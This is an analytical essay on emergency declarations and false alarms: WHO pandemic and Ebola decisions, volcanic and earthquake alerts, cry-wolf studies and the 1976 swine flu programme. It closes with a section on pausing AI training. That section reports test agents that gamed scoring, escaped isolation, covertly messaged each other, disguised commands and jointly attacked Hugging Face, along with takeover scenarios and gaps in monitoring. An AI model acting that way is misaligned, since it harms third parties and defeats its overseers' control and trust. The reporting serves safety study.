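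Critics in the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. Journalists at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported in 2010 that some experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. Weeks before declaring a pandemic, WHO had also removed the words "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website. It kept the names of Emergency Committee members secret until the emergency ended, supposedly to protect them from pressure.

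A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, answered these charges in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised the secrecy about the members, the weak rules on conflicts of interest, the needlessly complicated phases and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

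This answer is convincing on the declaration itself, since a new virus was spreading between countries and nobody knew how deadly it was. H1N1 was not a false alarm either, as researchers estimated in 2012 that it had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Critics can fairly complain that governments had tied an expensive, nearly irreversible purchase to a trigger that did not depend on severity, and that secrecy left WHO unable to show its advisers were independent.

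### How consistently committees apply the criteria

Mullen and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements about nine events for *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern designations*. For each statement, they noted which of the three elements the committee relied on and how it explained its view. They found that committees interpreted the elements vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not explain which ones an event had met.

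During the Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC, a WHO committee declined to recommend declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had spread internationally, to Uganda. The acting chair explained that a declaration offered little to gain and potentially a lot to lose. That may have been sensible, but the definition of a PHEIC does not include weighing the benefits and harms of declaring one. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city on the Rwandan border.

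Mullen and colleagues could study only what committees published, and members may have reasoned more carefully in private. But states and the public can judge only by the published reasons. Weighing the likely reaction to a declaration is a political judgement, not a scientific one, so committees that quietly do this are also doing the Director-General's job.

Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared H1N1, Ebola and Zika in *Delays in global disease outbreak responses* (2018). The world responded faster when Americans were among the infected, but not when the outbreak was more severe. Three outbreaks are too few to establish a pattern, and Hoffman and Silverberg present their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

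### Ebola in 2026: declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, in the DRC and Uganda. In remarks published three days later, he said that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026).

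WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists his reasons under the three elements. Ituri, a province in the eastern DRC, had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Laboratories had found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples. At that rate, about 150 of the suspected patients would have had it, although an estimate from 13 samples is rough. At least four health workers had died, fighting made parts of the province hard to reach, and no vaccine or treatment for this virus had been approved. WHO considered the event extraordinary for these reasons.

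The evidence of international spread was stronger. On 15 and 16 May, doctors in Kampala, Uganda's capital, confirmed the disease in two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other. Two unconnected exported cases within 24 hours suggest a large outbreak at the source, because only a small share of infected people travel abroad. Daniela Manno of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, quoted by Science Media Centre España, also thought the number of suspected cases pointed to earlier undetected spread. For the third element, WHO argued that countries would have to cooperate to find out how far the virus had spread and contain it.

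The legal basis is less clear than the medical one. Article 12 allows a Director-General who agrees with the affected states to ask the committee only about recommendations, and Tedros relied on this provision after consulting both health ministers. But the same article also requires a Director-General to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether an emergency exists. A state could have objected on that ground, but the two states most concerned did not.

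The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was a PHEIC. According to Health Policy Watch, its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that its main aim had been "to support the decision" and to decide whether the event qualified. These aims conflict somewhat, because a committee would find it hard to disagree once an emergency has been announced. Announcing first gained WHO only two days, but the 2014 emails show that officials can put off convening a committee for weeks, and a Director-General who can act alone cannot blame a delay on waiting for one to meet.

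The committee's advice changed the tone of the recommendations. On 17 May WHO had told all countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures had "no basis in science". WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published on 22 May, states more cautiously that WHO did not at that time recommend suspending flights or refusing entry. The new recommendations also set out different duties for three groups of countries: those with cases, their neighbours and all others.

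The declaration did not stop the epidemic.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 (suspected) |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 (suspected) |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

By late August, the Bundibugyo outbreak was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records the committee's "grave concern" about its growth. The Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and health experts who had reviewed the response to COVID-19, was blunter, choosing the title *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

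Growth has since slowed in relative terms. Confirmed cases rose more than a hundredfold in the 98 days to 26 August, partly because laboratories were catching up, and roughly doubled in the next 98. But the DRC was still confirming about 60 new cases a day in late November. Health workers were following up 79 to 84 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 died outside treatment centres by WHO's count, where they could easily have infected relatives. A WHO declaration cannot stop the violence that keeps health workers out of some areas.

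Uganda, by contrast, had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. WHO recognised the end of its outbreak on 27 August, after 42 days without a new case. The same declaration covered Uganda and the DRC, so the difference must lie mostly in what each government could do on the ground. Nobody knows how the epidemic would have grown with less money and attention, so the DRC's experience doesn't show that declaring early was useless.

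On 18 November, after the committee's third meeting, Tedros declared that the emergency was still in force. A week later he issued new recommendations, which call for faster trials of vaccines and treatments (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026).

### A higher tier, but no lower one

The emergency was also the first under the 2024 amendments to the Regulations, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out. The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments in June 2024, but they took effect only in September 2025.

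Many critics objected that a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is either declared or not, with nothing in between. In January 2020, several members of the COVID-19 committee thought it too early for a declaration and asked for an intermediate level. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, describe one proposal with three levels, similar to the graded alert levels that volcanologists use. Level 1 would mean a high-risk outbreak in one country, level 2 limited spread to several countries, and level 3 large clusters in several countries with continuing local transmission.

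States instead added a top level, the "pandemic emergency", which is a PHEIC that meets further conditions. The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require a rapid, coordinated response from whole governments and societies. The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as any other PHEIC.

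The case for the higher tier comes from early 2020. Many governments did little in the weeks after the PHEIC declaration of 30 January, and acted only around 11 March, when Tedros first used the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning under the Regulations. A formal top level might have prompted them sooner. But it might also lead them to take an ordinary PHEIC less seriously, and an outbreak can be severe without reaching the top level. WHO has not declared a pandemic emergency over the DRC's epidemic, even after more than 6,000 deaths, because the disease has not spread widely in several countries.

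Negotiators also considered a lower tier, the "early action alert". The Director-General would have used it to send states information and non-binding advice about an event that did not yet amount to a PHEIC. States dropped it before they adopted the amendments by consensus.

Supporters wanted a warning that WHO could issue before a full emergency, when containment is cheapest. WHO could have used it in June 2014 and in the week of 23 January 2020. Berman and Sharma think it would also have made WHO more open about what it knows. They explain that states hesitated because they feared for their reputations and expected other countries to restrict trade prematurely. A lower threshold also means more false alarms, and if every alert brought travel bans, poorer countries with frequent outbreaks would bear most of the cost.

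WHO's outbreak notices carry no agreed measures, and few ministers outside health departments read them, though they include risk assessments and are arguably already a lower tier of alert. The objection to the early action alert concerns how other countries would react. States could have kept the alert and dealt with that reaction by limiting travel bans or compensating the country that reported.

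### Why a government might stay silent

Suppose, using invented figures, that a health ministry finds a cluster of cases with a 10 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. If it became one, the foreign help brought by reporting it would save the country $50 million, so reporting is worth $5 million on average. If other countries would respond to the report with travel bans costing the country $20 million, it loses $15 million on average by reporting. Its neighbours might gain far more than that from the warning, but they do not pay for it.

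In November 2021, South African scientists detected Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government promptly told WHO. Within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, although Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before the announcement. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants.

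Uganda had a similar experience in 2026. Visiting Kampala in June, Tedros called the travel restrictions on the country unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). allAfrica also reported that in July the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, asked the United States to lift its restrictions.

In October Uganda also barred anyone who had been in the DRC from transiting the country, because two travellers from the DRC had passed through it and then tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). The health ministry threatened to prosecute people who entered by unauthorised routes. WHO had warned that bans would push people onto such routes.

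WHO's claim that travel restrictions have no basis in science is too sweeping. Closed borders kept COVID-19 largely out of New Zealand until most people there were vaccinated. The case for a ban is weaker for Ebola, because people do not pass it on before they have symptoms, so screening and contact tracing can prevent much of its spread. But screening missed two infected travellers in Uganda, and officials there could reasonably decide that screening was not enough. The Regulations set the right test, which is whether a less restrictive measure would protect people equally well, and each state applies that test to its own case.

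### By what authority?

WHO's Director-General consults the affected state before declaring an emergency, but the state cannot veto the declaration. This is a sensible compromise, since a veto would let a government hide an outbreak that endangers everyone else, while a Director-General who ignored the government would lose the access that investigators need. Consultation can still cause delay, as it did in 2014, when WHO staff feared offending governments that had no legal power to block a declaration.

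The process has become more open since 2009. The Director-General must now send states the committee's membership, its views and the supporting evidence, and then make them public. In its May 2026 statement, WHO first counted a patient in Kinshasa as confirmed, then published a correction the same day after a second test came back negative. Readers could see that the case for an emergency did not depend on that patient. They can also compare WHO's reasons with the definition, which Mullen and colleagues often could not do with earlier statements.

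Accountability for the result is weaker. No court can overturn a declaration, and disputes between WHO and a state go to the World Health Assembly, where all WHO's member states sit. In July 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed the declaration. He had the power to do so, and he announced the split himself, so governments could tell his judgement from the committee's.

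A change to the Regulations binds every state that does not reject it in time, whereas a treaty binds only states that ratify it. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. The other four had political objections, mostly that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty.

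The text gives that objection little support, since WHO's recommendations are not binding and the amendments did not change this. The objection is stronger as a complaint about procedure, because the deadline for rejecting amendments had just been cut from 18 months to 10, and a parliament can easily miss it. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using a category that some of the world's largest economies have not accepted.

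The United States went further and left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal, giving up its vote in the Assembly that oversees the Director-General. Argentina announced in 2025 that it would leave too. WHO can still declare an emergency, but a declaration relies on governments choosing to respond, and WHO had long depended on the United States as its largest donor.

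## Ending an alert and keeping trust after a false alarm

Officials who declare an emergency or order an evacuation also have to decide when to end it. This can be harder than starting it, because warning signals rarely stop on a particular day. For example, the daily rate of aftershocks falls by about 90% between day 1 and day 10 after an earthquake, but takes until day 100 to fall by 90% again, so by day 40 it barely changes from one day to the next.

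The official who ends an alert also takes a personal risk, because everyone will know whose decision it was if people return and the volcano then erupts. If the official keeps the town empty for another week, the harm is spread across thousands of families and nobody can prove that the week was unnecessary. On any single day, waiting is therefore safer for the official, but the evacuees run out of savings, lose jobs and miss school. In Guadeloupe in 1976, evacuees waited about two months after the main evidence for the evacuation had collapsed.

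### Rules for ending an alert

The cost-loss rule can help with this decision too. Suppose it costs 0.4 units to move a town's residents out and back, plus 0.15 units for each week they stay away, and that an evacuation would avert a loss of 20 units if the volcano erupted. A four-week evacuation then costs 1 unit, so officials should order it if the chance of an eruption in those weeks is above 5 percent. Once people have left, officials can no longer avoid the cost of moving them, so another four weeks away adds only 0.6 units and is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption in that time is above 3 percent.

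The threshold for ending an evacuation should start out lower than the threshold for ordering one. The gap prevents officials from moving families back and forth while the estimated risk wavers between 4 and 6 percent. Scientists at Pinatubo created a similar margin by requiring a waiting period before lowering an alert level.

But the weekly cost rarely stays constant. If it doubled to 0.3 units by the third month, as businesses failed, another four weeks would cost 1.2 units. Continuing the evacuation would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an eruption was above 6 percent, which is higher than the threshold for ordering it. Requiring near certainty that it is safe before letting people return therefore makes much more sense in the first weeks of an evacuation than in the fourth month.

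A measure with a fixed expiry date lapses unless officials renew it, so they have to justify continuing it. Japan's earthquake advisories end after a week, and WHO's temporary recommendations end after three months. Renewal can become routine, however, as it has in the polio emergency. A scheduled review leaves the measure in force but requires officials to look at the evidence again. Reviews are most useful when officials have written down beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

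### Santorini, 2025

In late January 2025, earthquakes began under the sea between the Greek islands of Santorini and Amorgos, sometimes only minutes apart. The largest reached magnitude 5.3, and more than 10,000 residents and tourists left, according to EMSC's *Earthquake sequence between Santorini Amorgos Islands since January the 27th 2025*. Santorini has only about 20,000 residents. Those who left did so without an evacuation order.

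Greek emergency plans include a phase of "increased preparedness" before an expected earthquake. *Increased Preparedness During the 2025 Santorini–Amorgos (Greece) Earthquake Swarm* (Mavroulis, Mavrouli and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use. The authorities sent extra staff and equipment to the islands, updated local emergency plans, issued phone alerts and offered first-aid courses. Few members of the public took part, and volunteers partly made up for this by concentrating on vulnerable people.

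Santorini declared a state of emergency on 6 February, to last until at least 3 March, according to the Royal Geographical Society. Amorgos followed on 12 February, Anafi on the 13th and Ios on the 15th. EMSC's records show that the earthquakes began to decrease on 12 February, so Anafi and Ios declared emergencies after the decline had started, when nobody could tell whether it would last.

On 24 February, scientists at the University of Athens said the earthquakes were in "gradual decline", but schools on the islands were still closed (Associated Press, 2025). They reopened in early March, around the time the emergency was due to expire. The authorities kept some precautions and warned residents about landslides, according to TerraDaily. The first cruise ship returned later that month. *Greece's Santorini welcomes first cruise ship after quakes* (Tagaris, 2025) reported that there had been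 no major damage and that the authorities planned a port for future evacuations.

Researchers later found more than 60,000 earthquakes between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Machine Learning Detected More Than 60,000 Earthquakes During 2025 Santorini Sequence* (2026). If officials had waited for complete quiet, they might have kept schools closed for months longer. The emergency's expiry date gave them an occasion to end it based on the decline in earthquakes alone, before anyone had established the cause. In September 2025, a study in *Nature* concluded that a sheet of magma had risen quickly from deep in the crust and set off the earthquakes, as the science journalist Andrews (2025) reported.

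The voluntary departures also made the alert easier to end, because there was no evacuation order to lift and each family could decide when to return. But families who could not afford to leave were less protected, and those who left bore the cost themselves. Construction had also stopped, and seasonal workers had left.

The government then promoted Santorini as "a safe, well-organized, and responsible tourism destination", according to Travel Tomorrow. This promised more than the scientists could. One of them, Nomikou, said in The Greek Herald's *Experts remain vigilant as seismic activity near Santorini subsides* that it was crucial to keep monitoring Kolumbo, a nearby underwater volcano. The government could have said that earthquakes had become much rarer and that monitoring would continue, which would have remained true even if the earthquakes had picked up again.

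### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

A hazard notice caused years of resentment in Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort on the edge of California's Long Valley caldera, although nobody had ordered an evacuation. Four earthquakes above magnitude 6 had struck the area in May 1980, and scientists then found that the ground had risen about 25 centimetres. After further earthquake swarms, the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard on 28 May 1982, according to its *Tilt measurements at Long Valley caldera, California, May-August 1982* (1982).

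In 1982, residents of Mammoth Lakes read about the volcanic hazard notice in the newspaper before it was officially announced, because state and federal procedures had delayed the announcement. The story ran just before the Memorial Day weekend under the headline "Mammoth Area Tremors Hint at Volcanism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022). The notice was the lowest of three alert levels, below "watch" and "warning", but merchants and local politicians blamed it for the economic trouble that followed.

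In January 1983 a large earthquake swarm reminded scientists of the earthquakes before the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, and they nearly raised the notice to a watch. The swarm faded without an eruption. In 1984 the Survey replaced the three steps with two: informal sharing of information, and a formal warning if an event seemed likely. That summer it declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat to public safety.

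The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* reported that the Survey's leaders had made the change without consulting the scientists who studied the caldera. The mayor pro tem, Gary Flynn, said he and others had lobbied hard with letters and phone calls. The Survey's director, Dallas Peck, denied that the letters had influenced him. He said the old scheme, adapted from weather warnings, suited hurricanes but not hazards that nobody could predict.

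Peck's reason was sound, and the earthquakes and ground movement had decreased. The Survey might have been able to lift the notice under its old rules. But it changed the rules at about the same time, so residents couldn't tell whether the volcano had become less dangerous or the Survey had given in. Many concluded that the Survey had reversed its view, although one of its scientists, Roy Bailey, said the geology had not really changed.

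The resentment also affected safety. The county and state built a second road out of town as an escape route, but no signs in town directed drivers to it. A small marker called it the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop". Flynn took credit for the name and said police would direct traffic there in an emergency.

*A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information* (Hill, 2002) describes how the Survey later worked with California's emergency office on a colour-coded scale that linked the volcano's state to planned responses. Residents came to accept the danger only after more than a decade of frequent meetings with scientists and further earthquakes. Volcanic carbon dioxide killed four people in the area in 1998 and 2006, so the hazard was real even though no eruption came.

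### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of response to warnings after false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in laboratory experiments published in 1984. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it and then threatened them again. Their heart rates and other signs of fear rose less the second time. But people can be less afraid of a warning and still obey it, so researchers also needed to study what people do.

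LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms reduce trust in warnings. For each of a series of winter nights, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt the roads of an invented town. Salting cost money, but leaving a road untreated cost much more if it froze. Some groups received advice that produced more false alarms. The 354 participants trusted and followed such advice less, but the effect was only moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing did make a significant difference, and it also improved their decisions.

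Researchers can use US tornado warnings to study the effects of false alarms, because about three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms and the ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 onwards, allowing for factors such as the storm's strength and the length of the warning. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent false-alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratio typically varies between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, so areas with many false alarms might have had more casualties for other reasons.

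Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters also miss more tornadoes and people have less time to take cover, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

Two household surveys looked at behaviour more directly and reached opposite results.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
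|---|---|---|
| Sample | 804 phone interviews after 17 weather events, 2008 to 2010 | About 4,160 online responses in the south-eastern US, 2016 |
| Actual false-alarm ratio in the county | A higher ratio went with less protective action | No significant link |
| Ratio that residents believed | No significant link | A higher ratio went with slightly more protective action |

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done in a storm within the past month. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. If 70 percent would otherwise have acted, about 66 percent would at the higher ratio. The odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, were about 39 percent lower. Most respondents thought false alarms were rare,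 so they cannot have been reacting to an accurate idea of the ratio. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample responded, and the study covered only 17 events, so the results could reflect other differences between a few counties.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that residents estimated, on average, that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure in their counties averaged nearly 90 percent. About 58 percent said a false alarm made them more likely to heed the next warning, and 38 percent said they would second-guess it. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger. The survey relied on what residents remembered or expected to do. Most of their counties also had high false-alarm ratios, which makes any effect of differences in the ratio harder to detect.

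This research suggests that frequent false alarms somewhat reduce people's response to warnings but do not make most people ignore them. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier studies, including some of hurricanes and floods, had found no effect. But the effect can be stronger in some places. The mayor of Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, told Nautilus that sirens went off falsely so often that residents stopped going to the evacuation site.

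None of this shows what happens after one very disruptive false alarm. Someone who shelters from a tornado usually loses less than an hour. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, or less than an hour per person each year. If 70,000 people in Guadeloupe each stayed away from home for four months, that was about 200 million person-hours, or nearly 2,900 hours each. They did not have dozens of similar warnings to learn from, and some lost their livelihoods. A false alarm on that scale may also make governments less willing to act next time, which a survey of households would not detect.

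### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

The US government's swine flu programme was a false alarm of this kind. Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the programme from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had requested. Fineberg later led the review of WHO's response to H1N1.

In January 1976, flu spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit died after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in his sample and three others. Further tests showed that 13 recruits had fallen ill and up to 500 had caught the virus. The virus was spreading between people, almost nobody under 50 had immunity, and it resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans. But by March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

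On 10 March an expert committee met to advise the CDC. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but did not state these figures at the meeting. If there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, and a 2 percent chance that such a pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1918, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the decision "go or no go". Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

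President Gerald Ford announced later in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers. An unrelated outbreak of what became known as Legionnaires' disease frightened Congress, which passed a law in August directing injury claims to the federal government. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccinations. The deaths were coincidental, but a CDC official explained only afterwards that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day.

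In November, doctors in Minnesota began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. It appeared to be about eleven times as common in vaccinated people as in unvaccinated people. The risk was still small, about 1 in 105,000, which implies roughly 380 cases among the more than 40 million people vaccinated. Many people would have accepted that risk in a severe pandemic, but there was no pandemic, and the government halted the programme on 16 December.

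Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining several decisions into one. Manufacturers had to know within two weeks whether to buy the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the government could decide later whether to inject anyone. At the March meeting, committee member Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

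Making the vaccine but holding it until a second outbreak would have saved little money, because the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the planned $134 million. But no second outbreak came, so nobody would have been injected or suffered side effects. The objection at the time was that the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Some state officials later claimed that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a second outbreak. Nobody tested this, and a fast pandemic could have killed many people in two months. Waiting for a trigger would have been risky, but if Sencer had proposed one, Ford could have weighed that risk against the risk of vaccinating 200 million people unnecessarily.

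The programme's effect on public trust is unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it had done little to change general opinion, but found that officials and scientists were still distressed more than a year later.

### Keeping trust

The best-supported way to keep trust is to state the probability when issuing the warning. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this directly, though with hypothetical roads and small stakes. Stating the probability also helps people judge a false alarm more fairly. Officials who announce a 10 percent chance of an eruption are not proved wrong when none occurs, as they would be if they had announced that one was coming.

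There is less evidence that explaining a false alarm afterwards helps. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, but 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and a few spoke of lies. There was no official procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. An explanation might correct the harsher view, but people who held it were no less likely to take protective action. Still, explanations take little effort and can correct specific errors, as when USGS published the causes of ShakeAlert's false earthquake alert. The CDC could have prevented much of the alarm in Pittsburgh by publishing the expected number of deaths before the first injection.

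None of these studies tested whether compensation makes people more willing to obey the next warning. The main argument for it is fairness, since evacuees and shopkeepers bear the costs of a precaution that officials chose on everyone's behalf. The insurers' refusal in 1976 also shows that uncertainty about who will pay can delay a measure for months. Compensation should cover losses whether or not the disaster comes, because people must decide whether to cooperate before they know if it will.

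More evidence supports published reviews, though it comes from cases rather than experiments. In February 1977 Califano had to decide whether to release stocks of a vaccine that protected against both swine flu and another strain, which had broken out in a Florida nursing home. He added outside experts to the usual advisers and opened their meeting to the public and the press. He released the vaccine for high-risk groups only, and newspapers praised the decision and its openness. Neustadt and Fineberg also approved, but they were working for Califano, and a limited release was much easier to defend than vaccinating a whole country.

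A review also needs a record of what officials assumed at the start. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend publishing these assumptions before the decision, along with the evidence that would change the decision. Ford had no such list in summer 1976. His advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. That was as true in July as in March, so he had no agreed reason to stop even after months without a new case.

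## How far the lessons carry over to halting AI training

A government considering a halt to frontier AI training would get advice much like what President Ford heard about swine flu in 1976, that a disaster is possible but nobody knows how likely. AI models did several alarming things in 2026, but no record of earlier episodes shows how often such incidents come before something worse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

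In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, though no human had told them to. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit security flaws. It ran many copies as agents, programs that use computer tools to work through a task step by step, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

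Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that a scoring program would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

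OpenAI had several warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know about the message board |
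| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents using the board | On-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal software service | Security staff rebuild the service, and testing resumes |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials, days after the attack | OpenAI starts stopping test runs and links the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

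Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. Judging the decision of 27 June would require knowing how many similar alerts staff had handled and how many of them were harmless. The same is true of the earthquake predictions that reached Chinese officials before Tangshan. The failure in late May is easier to criticise, because the people who later had to decide lacked information that their company already had.

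The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can organise a large intrusion that no human directed, and that a leading company can fail to notice for days. It is weaker evidence about what such agents would do outside a test, because these agents' goal was a passing score and OpenAI had left out protections it gives its customers. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a hundredfold. The outside researchers also concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had disguised some of its commands, so the researchers could not be sure the records were complete.

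One of the three, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the sequence she has in mind, agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. There is no scale for measuring this, so the figure is a personal impression. But she also made a testable forecast that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027.

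OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because of evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach its highest danger rating for hacking ability, which Astra later did. No outside body decided when the slowdown should begin or end.

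### Anthropic's intrusions and METR's reviews

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Meta and Anthropic both said that their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Anthropic has also reported that agents escaped their closed environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the incidents at his company and elsewhere as similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe, and argues that every frontier AI company should act as if that attack had happened to it.

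If Amodei is right that these incidents were less severe, they reveal less about how much harm agents could do than the attack on Hugging Face does. They do show that the problem goes beyond one company's carelessness. But the disclosures came when every developer had reason to search its records, so the cluster does not show that intrusions had become more common. Brazilian doctors similarly found more babies with small heads once they were looking for them.

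In August Anthropic also argued, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

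This reassurance gets weaker with each more capable model. The review is also limited as evidence because the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Such a review can expose gaps in a company's reasoning, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger that does not appear in the company's own data.

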